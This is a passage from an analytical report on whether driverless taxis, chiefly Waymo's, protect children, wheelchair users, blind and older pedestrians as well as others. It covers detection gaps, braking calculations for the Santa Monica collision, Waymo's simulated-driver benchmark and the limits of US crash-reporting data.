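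These results don't separate children from adults, but geometry gives some idea of the difference. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, about 185 would land on an adult 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide at 20 metres, and about 82 on a child two-thirds as tall and wide. At 50 metres, about 30 would land on the adult and 13 on the child. The child at 20 metres returns more points than the adult at 50, so at the distances where a car on a slow street has to brake, a child in full view normally returns plenty of points for the software to use.

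Adding a second sensor shrinks the gap in missed detections between children and adults, but the car may still miss children at a higher rate. Suppose the camera software misses 24% of adults and 44% of children, roughly the averages in the photograph tests, and the lidar software misses 10% of each. If the two fail independently, both miss 2.4% of adults and 4.4% of children. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 2, but the car still misses children almost twice as often. In practice the sensors won't fail independently, because someone who is far away or half hidden is hard for both to detect.

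Lidar also has trouble with dark clothing, which reflects little of the laser light. In experiments with a robot rather than a car, *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found gaps in the lidar data for people in dark clothes, even when they stood close to the sensor. When one participant wore a reflective vest over black cotton, the lidar registered only the vest. An earlier test of two lidars, *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), concluded that colour makes little difference for cars, but it measured the distance to flat targets about 2.4 metres away, where black changed the reading by only about 2 centimetres. Both findings can be true, because a lidar can give accurate distances for the points it receives and still receive too few of them.

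Bad weather makes this worse. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) put a mannequin and several boards 15 metres from a lidar. When people could see 40 metres through the fog, the lidar barely registered the lower part of the mannequin or a board that reflected 5% of the light. At 80 metres' visibility, it registered all of them. Radar is usually used to deal with fog and rain, but *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) found that heavy rain affected the number of radar points from a pedestrian dummy at close range.

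A small child already returns fewer points than an adult, so a dark coat on a foggy morning could leave the software with very few. There is no sign that children wear dark clothes more often than adults.

### Many images instead of one

The photograph tests give the detector one chance to find each person. A car gets a new image many times a second, but whether the extra images help depends on why the detector missed the person.

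If misses are random and independent from one image to the next, the chance of missing someone in *k* images in a row is the single-image miss rate raised to the power *k*. If the cause of a miss persists across images, extra images barely reduce the chance of missing the person in all of them. The table compares two imaginary detectors with the same single-image miss rates, 24% for adults and 44% for children. The first misses people at random, while the second never finds 20% of adults and 40% of children and rarely misses anyone else.

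| Images in a row | Random misses: adults | Random misses: children | Lasting causes: adults | Lasting causes: children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 1.6% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 0.03% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

If misses are random, the gap almost disappears after ten images, or one second at ten images a second. The detector would still find a child on average about 0.05 seconds later than an adult, and at 17 mph the car would travel about a foot further in that time. If misses have lasting causes, the full 20-point gap remains. A test on separate photographs can't distinguish between these two detectors, because they have identical results on the first image.

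Real detectors probably have both brief and lasting misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors have trouble with people whose legs are together, but a walking person's next step moves the legs apart. The detectors also had trouble with people seen from the side and people whose lower bodies were hidden. Those misses can last, since a child crossing the road may stay side-on to the car the whole way, and a parked car hides her legs in every image until she steps clear of it.

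A child's small size lasts as well, but it matters less as the car gets closer. A car doing 17 mph takes 2.6 seconds to go from 40 metres away to 20, and by then the child looks twice as tall in the image. If size causes most of the age gap in detection, a child in plain view should be easy to detect well before the car has to brake. The worrying cases are children who first come into view at short range.

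### Braking for something unrecognised

A car can also brake for a child whom lidar has registered only as a solid object, but this doesn't always protect the child. The developer has to set how many lidar points, over how many scans, count as a solid object, because lidar can also pick up exhaust fumes, and a car that brakes for them risks being hit from behind. Braking for unidentified objects also works best when they are already in the car's path. If the software recognises a child at the kerb, the car can slow down in case she runs out, but an unidentified object beside the road is no reason to slow down. A car can also register an obstacle and still fail to brake in time, as Uber's car did in Tempe.

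These three protections make it unlikely that a 20-point detection gap on photographs leads to a similar gap in the chance of being hit. For a child in plain view on a dry day, the difference in detection time is probably a fraction of a second. It could be larger when something such as fog or a row of parked cars weakens several protections at once. Only the companies have the data to measure the difference.

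### Hidden and running children

Children could be at greater risk even if the software detected them exactly as well as adults. They run more, and an ordinary saloon car, at under five feet tall, hides most nine-year-olds but leaves an adult's head in view.

Suppose a row of stopped cars is 4 feet from the path of a driverless car doing 17 mph. An adult who steps out from between them at a walking pace of 4 feet per second takes one second to reach the car's path, and the car covers 25 feet in that time. A child running at 10 feet per second takes 0.4 seconds, and the car covers 10 feet. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 12 feet. The car can therefore take half a second to react and still stop for the adult, but it can't stop before reaching the child's path even if it brakes the instant she appears.

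*ReactBench-AD* (November 2026) gives some idea of how often braking cannot prevent a collision when an object appears late. The benchmark inserts objects into the path of a car in recorded driving scenes and tests whether research driving software reacts. When the look-ahead time to the object was half a second, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22% of the samples from one collection and 28% from another. At the longer look-ahead times, braking could have prevented all of the collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a similar case, a simulated collision in which another vehicle came out from behind an obstruction too late for the Waymo to slow down much.

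Children's movements are also harder to predict because, as Brandão notes, they vary more than adults'. Some prediction research has ignored this difference. *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (2017) omitted age because it is hard to record in real traffic. It estimated where each person would be over the next eight seconds by extending a curve through their last four observed positions. This works for an adult walking steadily across a street, but not for a six-year-old who turns back for a dropped glove. Newer models are much more sophisticated, but they too must be trained on enough recordings of children.

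A two-year-old girl fell on a crosswalk in San Francisco in late August 2026, just as a Waymo was pulling away from a stop sign. According to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026), her father pushed a stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. He believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo says the car stopped before he pushed the stroller. In both accounts, the car had detected the pedestrians. The dispute is over whether it would have stopped for a child who fell.

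### The braking distance in Santa Monica

The collision in Santa Monica is the best-documented case of a driverless taxi hitting a child, and it doesn't appear to have begun with a missed detection. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, then braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB's preliminary account also gives the car's speed as 17 mph and says that video shows it braking, but doesn't give its speed at contact or say when it detected the girl.

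When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers:

contact speed² = approach speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

From Waymo's figures, the last term is 17² − 6² = 253, with speeds in mph. If the car had been travelling below √253, or about 15.9 mph, and had braked just as hard from the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the girl.

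| Approach speed | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops about a foot short |
| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 25 mph (the speed limit) | 19 mph |

If the car had been going just over 1 mph slower, it would not have hit her. At the speed limit, it would have hit her at more than three times the actual impact speed. Waymo's figures are rounded, so the speed below which the car would have missed her could be anywhere from about 15.4 to 16.6 mph. A slower car would also have covered less distance between detecting her and braking, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear, so the calculation, if anything, slightly underestimates how much a lower speed would have helped her.

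The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. A car still doing 15 mph at that point would have stopped just in time.

Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the Waymo was probably speeding inside the zone moments earlier. That is possible, but the published facts don't establish it. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes roughly 10 to 12 feet, so the car was doing 17 mph about 28 feet after the zone ended. If it was doing 15 mph at the end of the zone, it needed to accelerate at only about 0.08 g to reach that speed, which is gentle. The car had just turned a corner and may well have been speeding up. Newton also writes that the NTSB cleared the car of reckless driving, but the agency's preliminary account contains no such finding.

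### An attentive driver and a careful one

Waymo added that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The Robot Report pointed out that this is difficult to verify because the company has released no video. The figure comes from a computer model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, describes how the model works.

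The model measures response time from the first surprising evidence of danger, an idea that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains in more detail. In Santa Monica, that would be the moment the girl began to emerge. The model calculates the response time with a formula fitted to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road, and the time is shorter when the danger becomes obvious quickly. The simulated driver then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching full force in just over a quarter of a second. The model also simulates swerving left and right.

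The simulated human is a demanding standard because it always watches the road and is given the best result of three manoeuvres. Real drivers sometimes look away, and they have to choose a manoeuvre without knowing which will work best. Waymo's simulations of the fatal crashes in Chandler included 16 conflicts in which its software had to take urgent action. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and the simulated human avoided 10.

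The 14 mph figure is also plausible. If both drivers braked the way the model describes, starting to brake about a quarter of a second later than the Waymo would be enough for the simulated human to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. A computer could well react that much faster than a person.

But the model gives the simulated human the same approach speed as the Waymo, so it estimates what an attentive person would have done if they had also been doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. Koopman objects that a careful person would already have slowed down. A child coming out from between vehicles at school drop-off, he writes, "is not an exotic, unexpected event". Scanlon and colleagues themselves distinguish between avoiding a conflict, for example by allowing for areas the driver can't see, and reacting once it has begun, and they say that their model measures only the reaction.

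By the same figures, a human driver with the model's braking and the same quarter-second handicap would have hit the girl no harder than the Waymo did if approaching at about 13 mph. At about 12.5 mph, the driver would have stopped before reaching her. Driving at 12.5 mph instead of 17 adds less than a second and a half to the time it takes to pass 100 feet of queued cars.

So Waymo's car probably did react better than a person would have, as the company claims, but Koopman is right that this doesn't show it was driving carefully enough. He gives no evidence of how fast careful people drive past that school, though. The Waymo was already 8 mph below the speed limit, and many human drivers may go faster. The scene may also have looked more ordinary than he suggests. He relies on NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which describes a double-parked SUV, while the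 NTSB, which has video, describes cars queuing at a stop sign. Still, NHTSA also lists other children and a crossing guard nearby, and either would be a good reason to slow down. Measuring drivers' speeds beside the queue on a few school mornings would show how the Waymo's speed compares.

The choice of model matters beyond this one crash because Waymo also uses the model to test new software. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain that the software must do at least as well as the simulated human in each group of conflicts. The tests use recordings from a test track, some made with pedestrian mannequins, and include people or vehicles hidden from view. The simulated human reacts faster in tests with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles. Waymo counts a collision with a child as serious if the estimated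 risk of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians, because a child is more likely to come into contact with the lower part of the car.

Those are sensible allowances for children's vulnerability once a conflict has begun. But if the simulated human starts at the car's approach speed, software that drives too fast past a row of parked cars can still pass the test. Waymo has other tests that might catch this, including simulations of ordinary driving.

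In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor model that it says can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks (Waymo, 2026). This could answer much of Koopman's objection, but the published evidence so far concerns other situations. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, tested it on a car braking ahead and on an oncoming car that cuts across the driver's path, but not on pedestrians. Their simulated driver also assumes that others will follow the rules of the road until there is strong evidence that they won't. That is reasonable for oncoming cars, but a careful driver outside a school relies on this assumption much less. Waymo could run ReD on the Santa Monica collision and publish how fast it approaches the queue.

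Two federal investigations may also produce an answer, though neither agency has announced a conclusion. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 January 2026 to determine whether the car used appropriate caution. The agency said it would examine how the automated driving system is meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what it does after a collision. The NTSB released a preliminary account on 3 March 2026 that gives no probable cause. The car's logs should show how fast it was going when it left the 15 mph zone, and whether its software had slowed it because of the queue or was still accelerating it towards 25 mph.

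## People who hardly appear in the test data: disabled and older pedestrians

The standard driving datasets don't label who uses a white cane or a walking frame, so researchers can't use them to calculate how often detectors miss these people. They can measure this for children, because annotators can pick children out in street photographs. People with canes or frames also appear so rarely in the test data that a detector could miss half of them and still get an excellent overall score.

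### Missing people and missing labels

*X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, have no labels for mobility aids. The driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 both have a wheelchair label, so the paper slightly overstates the problem when it says disabled people are "entirely absent" from large datasets. But nuScenes contains only about 500 boxes around wheelchair users, compared with more than 200,000 around other adults, and its standard detection test leaves out the wheelchair users. Its annotators labelled 20-second clips twice a second, so one person can account for 40 boxes, and the 500 boxes could show as few as 13 people. Waymo's public dataset labels people only as pedestrians or cyclists.

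Such small numbers would make any miss rate very uncertain. If a detector missed ten of 25 wheelchair users, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

Older people do appear in street images, but the tests by age described earlier sorted people only into children and adults. An 80-year-old counts as an adult, so the adult average would hide a high miss rate among older people.

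More labels would help, but Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) argue in *Disability, Bias, and AI* that labels can't solve the whole problem. Many disabilities are invisible, so an annotator can't tell from a photograph that a pedestrian is deaf, for example. Some disabilities come and go within a day, and collecting data on disability can mean more surveillance of disabled people.

Driverless taxis must pass many wheelchair users, so the companies that run them could measure miss rates for this group much better than the public datasets allow. Waymo and its rivals don't publish those rates.

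### The woman who moves backwards

The best-known evidence about disabled pedestrians is a story told by Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design at OCAD University in Canada. She tested how automated-vehicle software would respond in a simulation to a friend who travels backwards in her wheelchair, pushing with her feet. The cars drove on and hit the woman. The developers then trained the software on more wheelchair users, and Treviranus says it made the same mistake with greater confidence.

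This is an expert's anecdote, with no published experiment that others could check. DREDF (2022), a US disability rights organisation, repeats the first half of the story without naming the researcher and calls such evidence anecdotal. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend called Adam who moves in the same way because of cerebral palsy. She predicts that machines will misunderstand him, but reports no test with vehicle software. We can't estimate how common the failure is because we don't know which models she later tested, or how many times.

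The detail about confidence is plausible, though. Suppose 99% of wheelchair users in the training data move in the direction they face. A model trained on a few of them might give a 70% chance that the next one will do so, while a model trained on thousands would give 99%. The second model would predict better on average but be more confident in its wrong prediction about this woman. Treviranus points out that analysts also often remove unusual data as noise before training, which would leave out people like Adam.

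Once the woman is moving, the car can measure her direction from a few successive images, and good software should give that measurement more weight than her posture. She is in more danger while she waits at the kerb with her back to the road she is about to enter, because a model that relies on posture would predict that she will move away from it.

People misread this way of moving as well. Treviranus writes that when Adam reaches an intersection, well-meaning pedestrians may grab his wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement.

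### Tests with simulated and filmed pedestrians

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They added wheelchairs and white canes to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and generated 72,000 images. These contained about 225,000 pedestrians, of whom 18,803 used wheelchairs and 25,575 used canes. The researchers also collected 383 real images of 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users from online sources, mainly YouTube videos.

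They tested Mask R-CNN, a standard research detector that traces each person's outline instead of drawing a box. The scores are average precision out of 100, which also accounts for false alarms. The 2019 skin-tone test used the same measure.

| Test images | Training images | Other pedestrians | Cane users | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | COCO | 30.2 | 36.0 | 8.9 |
| Simulated | COCO and simulated | 62.8 | 47.4 | 31.3 |
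| Real | COCO | 48.8 | 69.0 | 22.5 |
| Real | COCO, simulated and real | 38.5 | 55.7 | 30.3 |

Wheelchair users have the lowest score in every row. Cane users scored unexpectedly high in the real images, probably because the videos tended to show them alone and near the centre of the frame.

These scores can't be converted into miss rates. A detector scores lower if it finds a wheelchair user but traces the chair as part of the person, even though a car would still have the information it needs to brake. The same false alarms also lower a small group's score more than a large group's. But rarity can't explain most of the wheelchair result, because cane users were nearly as rare in the simulated images, and their detection scores were still higher than other pedestrians' before the extra training.

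Training on simulated images more than tripled the score for wheelchair users in the simulator. The score for other pedestrians rose by more points, so the gap between the two groups grew from 21 points to 32. A model trained to recognise different kinds of pedestrian scored 38.0 on wheelchair users, but only 26.0 when the test included designs of mobility aid absent from its training data. A developer who collects images of one or two common wheelchairs may therefore learn little about how the car will respond to other designs.

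Simulated images were also a poor substitute for real ones. A model trained on COCO scored 22.5 on real wheelchair users, but only 5.1 after further training on simulated images alone. Adding simulated images to real ones helped slightly.

The models almost completely failed to detect the canes themselves, scoring below 1 in the simulated tests. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) reports that entrants in a later competition raised this to 8%. A car can avoid someone without recognising their cane, but it then lacks the clearest sign that the person can't see the car coming.

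A newer dataset, BlindWays, records how blind people move. The University of Maryland's *Capturing How Blind Pedestrians Navigate Their Environments to Expand Accessibility* describes how participants walked eight city routes with canes or guide dogs while 18 sensors tracked their movements. These recordings should make simulated blind pedestrians more realistic. But *A Multimodal Dataset For Urban Navigation By Blind Individuals* (2024) describes only 11 participants, ten of them blind and one with low vision, which is too few to represent the full range of ways blind people walk.

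### How a disability could lead to a collision

An unusual shape can lead software to predict the wrong movement even after it has detected someone. In X-World, the models often confused wheelchairs with bicycles and other two-wheeled vehicles. A car that makes this mistake may predict that a wheelchair user will travel along the lane when she is crossing it. Uber's software made that kind of prediction about Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle. Whittaker and colleagues ask whether similar software would misclassify people in wheelchairs.

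An adult sitting in a wheelchair is about as tall as a nine-year-old, so an ordinary parked car can hide either of them. Many electric wheelchairs can travel at 5 or 6 mph (7 to 9 feet per second), close to the speed of the running child in the earlier calculation. If a wheelchair user came out from behind a parked car at that speed, a driverless car might have too little room to stop.

Many blind pedestrians don't turn towards the road before they step into it. Software that relies on where people are facing, and was trained on sighted people, may therefore predict that they will stay on the pavement. Sighted pedestrians often make eye contact with a driver before crossing. An empty car removes that option, but this doesn't affect blind pedestrians, who never had it.

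Blind pedestrians depend on hearing, and electric cars are quiet at low speeds. US rules require new electric cars to make a warning sound at speeds up to about 19 mph, above which tyre noise is usually loud enough. Electric cars with human drivers have this problem too. But when a driverless car has stopped, a blind person also can't easily tell whether it is waiting for them or about to move, and there is no driver to call out to them.

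### Older people

An older person who walks slowly stays in the road longer. Someone walking at 4 feet per second crosses a 12-foot lane in 3 seconds, while someone walking at 2.5 feet per second takes 4.8 seconds. A car doing 25 mph covers another 66 feet in the extra 1.8 seconds. The car can measure the walker's speed, so a slow but steady pace should cause little trouble, but it is harder to predict that a tired person will slow down halfway across.

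The same impact is also more dangerous for older people. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph was about as likely to die or suffer severe injury as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. Older people's safety therefore depends more than most people's on whether a car keeps to the speed limit and how early it detects them and brakes.

### Wheelchair users' deaths under human drivers

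Driverless cars could narrow or widen the existing disparity in road deaths between pedestrians who use wheelchairs and other pedestrians. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, estimated how many wheelchair users died as pedestrians from 2006 to 2012. They had to estimate the number because the federal database of fatal crashes often doesn't record that the victim used a wheelchair.

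The estimate of wheelchair users' deaths comes from capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. It compares two incomplete lists. The federal database recorded 185 deaths of wheelchair users and a search of newspapers found 107, with 37 on both lists, so the newspaper search found 20% of the deaths on the federal list. If it found the same share of all such deaths, the total was about 107 / 0.20 = 535. A correction for small samples lowers this to 528, with a 95% interval of 409 to 647.

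The federal database listed only about a third of these deaths as those of wheelchair users. Most of the others were probably listed as ordinary pedestrian deaths, since Kraemer and Benton found in the database 67 of the 70 deaths that only newspapers had identified as those of wheelchair users. The crash reports that operators of driverless cars file have no field for disability.

| Pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people per year | Wheelchair users | General population |
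|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Men | 3.95 | 2.15 |
| Women | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 3.10 | 1.63 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 2.60 | 1.89 |
| Aged 65 and over | 1.85 | 2.42 |

Wheelchair users' overall pedestrian death rate was 36% higher than the general population's, a figure that advocates and journalists often repeat, but differences in age can account for the whole excess. More than half of wheelchair users were over 65, and in the general population older people have a higher pedestrian death rate than younger people. If wheelchair users had died at the general population's rate for each age group, there would have been about 530 deaths, almost exactly the number that Kraemer and Benton estimated. The higher risk for men is harder to explain by age, because the same calculation for men gives about 300 deaths, compared with an estimated 404.

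These rates also don't measure the danger of each crossing. Kraemer and Benton cite research showing that fear of traffic keeps some wheelchair users from getting around their communities. If wheelchair users cross half as many roads as other people and die at the same yearly rate, each crossing is twice as dangerous for them.

The figures are old, and US roads have since become more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists. CDC's *Trends in Pedestrian and Pedal Cyclist Injury Deaths* reports that their combined death rate rose from 2.1 per 100,000 in 2013 to 2.9 in 2023. The current baseline for wheelchair users is probably higher too.

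The crashes suggest that driverless cars could prevent many of these deaths. In 76% of the crashes with information on the driver's response, the records show no attempt to brake or steer away. About half of the crashes happened in daylight, and nearly half of the crashes at intersections involved someone in a crosswalk. Police thought poor visibility of the wheelchair user had contributed to only 15% of the crashes. A car that constantly monitors the road should do much better than drivers who never reacted, provided its software recognizes a wheelchair user as someone to stop for.

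Whether the gap narrows could also depend on whether one measures it as a difference or a ratio. Suppose that driverless cars reduced pedestrian deaths by 90% in general but by only 80% among wheelchair users. The difference between the two death rates would fall from 0.55 to 0.26 per 100,000, but the ratio of wheelchair users' death rate to the general rate would rise from 1.4 to 2.7. Wheelchair users would be much safer than before, but they would still have good reason to ask why the software protected them less.

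### Disabled passengers

Not having a driver can greatly benefit blind passengers. Blind people who use driverless taxis say they value travelling alone and not having to worry that a driver will refuse their guide dog. The US Justice Department sued Uber in 2025 over its drivers' treatment of disabled passengers, including those with service animals. A door-to-door ride can also spare blind people a walk along a dangerous road to a bus stop.

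But passengers also have to get safely between the car and the door. A human driver can warn a blind passenger that there is a cycle lane between the car and the kerb, or guide her round a hole in the pavement. A driverless taxi that stops across the street from her destination leaves her to cross alone. People who need longer to get out are also at more risk if the car moves too soon.

In an emergency, a remote agent can talk to passengers and call for help but can't lift anyone out of a damaged car. When a Waymo stopped on a teenager's foot in Scottsdale, it stayed there for more than eight minutes, though a driver could have moved it in seconds. A passenger who can't shout or reach a phone might wait even longer for help.

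People who travel seated in their wheelchairs mostly can't use driverless taxis yet. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* that no current car both meets Waymo's specifications and takes wheelchairs. Designers of such cars will have to make sure that the wheelchair and its user are properly secured without a driver's help.

A normal three-point seat belt doesn't fit most passengers in wheelchairs, according to Hitosugi, Kuwahara and Nakamura (2024) in *Proposal for nationwide registration of injuries or fatalities*. In a crash, the belt may cut into the abdomen or let the person hit the inside of the vehicle. *Causes of severe injuries in wheelchair user motor vehicle passengers* reports that 25 passengers in wheelchairs died and 201 were severely injured in ordinary vehicles in Japan from 2017 to 2022. Of the 25 who died,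 23 were wearing seat belts.

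## Whether crash reports could reveal a difference between groups

Researchers could count those deaths in Japan only because the records noted that the passengers used wheelchairs. In the United States, the public crash reports that companies file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order have no field for the age or disability of the person struck. Even with such a field, the reports would cover too few crashes to show whether driverless cars hit one group more often than another.

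### What the federal reports contain

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report some crashes on public roads if its automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company has five days to report a crash if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle in the crash struck a "vulnerable road user". It must include a less serious crash in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the driverless car hit something, or the driverless car was the only vehicle involved.

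The order defines vulnerable road users to include people travelling in wheelchairs, so a company must report every crash in which a wheelchair user is struck. However, the form has no box for recording that the person was using a wheelchair.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines all 137 data fields in the public files before June 2025. They include the weather, the road surface, and whether every passenger wore a seat belt. No field records the age, sex, race or disability of anyone outside the car. NHTSA then shortened the form, and it describes the change as removing fields. In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA told the White House budget office, which must approve such forms, that this one contains no questions "of a sensitive nature".

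Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision on the shortened form. A copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the weather, the type of road and the car's software version, but describes the girl only as "Non-Motorist: Pedestrian". We know she was nine because the NTSB investigated the crash. A researcher who searched the coded fields for crashes involving children would not find this one.

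| What a researcher needs | What the public data contain |
|---|---|
| Who was struck | A category such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist" |
| How badly they were hurt | The worst injury to anyone in the crash |
| When it happened | The month, year and time of day |
| Where it happened | The city, but often no street address |
| How it happened | A narrative, which the company may redact |
| Age, sex, race or disability | No field |
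| Miles driven or people encountered | No field |

The narrative is the only part of a crash report where a company might mention a child or a wheelchair. It is also one of three items that a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objects to withholding narratives because they help researchers understand how a crash occurred. Redaction harms comparisons between groups even more, because researchers can count pedestrian crashes from the coded fields but can't tell which groups the pedestrians belonged to.

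Waymo (2025) publishes the dates, locations and zip codes of its crashes, which NHTSA withholds. A researcher could use them to find the same crashes in state police databases, which normally give the age and sex of injured people. Looking up Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes might take a few days. Some would be missing from the police data, which also often omit wheelchair use.

### The 2025 amendment

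The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and introduced the $1,000 threshold for minor ones. It also ended most duplicate reports from different companies. NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

The amendment probably did little damage to comparisons between groups of pedestrians, because companies must still report every strike on a pedestrian, however minor. An older and more important weakness is that reports can miss injuries that turn out to be worse than they first appeared. A company must update its report if it learns of such an injury, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that it doesn't have to look for this information. If a 75-year-old woman walks away from a collision and a hospital finds a broken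 hip the next day, the data may never include the fracture.

The order is still worth keeping. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies, calls it the only mandatory federal mechanism of this kind now operating.

### California and Britain

California separately requires companies to report any collision that damages property or hurts someone to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and the department publishes the reports. These can be more precise than the federal data. In one report, Waymo (2024) gives the time (12:59 p.m. on 6 July 2024) and the block of Mission Street in San Francisco of an alleged collision. According to Waymo, a cyclist passed in front of a stationary car, reached out and touched it, dropped the bicycle and fell over. This account shows why researchers can't treat every reported collision as evidence that the car endangered someone.

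California also collects some information about events without a crash. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The state's taxi regulator also collects data on trips and miles, which the federal order does not require.

Britain's ordinary police records are closer to what researchers need to compare groups. They give the age and sex of each person hurt in a reported collision and have separate codes for riders of mobility scooters and for road maintenance workers hit while on foot. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. If police also recorded whether a car was driving itself, researchers could compare children with adults without a new reporting system. They would still need to know how often the cars encountered each group.

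### What the crash data leave out

The clearest failure that affects one particular group, Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, does not appear in the crash data because the cars hit nobody and the order therefore required no reports. NHTSA learned of many of the violations from the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras. A group without cameras or an institution to speak for it, such as blind people at a crossing where the cars often fail to yield, would have much more trouble getting a similar pattern noticed.

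Crash reports also omit near misses because companies don't have to report them. For example, a father in San Francisco said a Waymo car had almost hit his toddler, and Waymo had no duty to report the incident.

The order also doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance or a fire engine without touching it. The delay can harm a patient who may be a mile away. Older people call ambulances more often than younger people, so they probably bear more of this risk, but crash reports would not show it. San Francisco's fire department had to compile its own list of such incidents.

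In 2026, NHTSA decided not to require companies to report near misses or mileage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it responded to public comments by explaining that near-miss reports would increase the burden on companies, and that it doesn't need mileage because it uses its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Leaving out mileage is reasonable for finding defects, since a single alarming crash can justify an investigation, but nobody can calculate a group's risk from a list of crashes alone.

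### What seven crashes can tell us

Suppose that children make up 10% of the pedestrians whom Waymo's cars encounter. If they face the same risk in each encounter as everyone else, each pedestrian injury crash has a 10% chance of involving a child. If they face three times the risk, their share of the crashes rises to

(3 × 10) / (3 × 10 + 90) = 25%

Waymo had counted seven pedestrian injury crashes by the end of June 2026. The table gives the chances of two results, assuming each crash injured one pedestrian.

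| Children's risk compared with others' | Children's share of crashes | Chance that none of the seven involves a child | Chance that exactly one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 48% | 37% |
| Double | 18% | 25% | 38% |
| Triple | 25% | 13% | 31% |

Even at triple the risk, there would have been a 13% chance of no child among the seven. At the end of March, when Waymo had counted six such crashes, the chance was 18% at triple the risk and 53% at equal risk, so another 51 million miles of driving made little difference.

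At least one of the seven should be a child, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries like those of the girl in Santa Monica. If she is the only one, we would learn almost nothing about children's relative risk, because a count of one is about equally likely whether their risk is the same as other pedestrians', double or triple. The 95% interval would run from about one-thirtieth of other pedestrians' risk to 12 times it.

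The ages of the pedestrians in Waymo's seven injury crashes could still show whether children are safer with its cars than with human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 pedestrian injury crashes. If 10% of those involved children, that would be about nine crashes. If no more than three of Waymo's seven involved children, we could be 95% confident that its cars injure fewer children than human drivers would, provided the benchmark is right. Waymo could publish the ages now, and they might well strengthen its case.

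This wouldn't work for a group that makes up only 1% of encounters, as wheelchair users might. Human drivers would be expected to have about one crash involving a wheelchair user over this distance. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers for wheelchair users, there would be a 39% chance of seeing no such crashes.

Comparing groups requires data on many more crashes. The next table shows roughly how many pedestrian injury crashes researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming they know each group's exact share of encounters.

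| Group's risk compared with others' | Group is 10% of encounters | Group is 1% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 450 | 4,000 |
| 2 times | 140 | 1,200 |
| 3 times | 50 | 400 |

Waymo has had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, so 140 such crashes would take about 5.4 billion miles. Driving that far would take 27 years at its current pace, or about five years if the fleet grows fivefold, as the company plans. Detecting a doubled risk for a group that makes up 1% of encounters would take nearly 50 years, even with the larger fleet.

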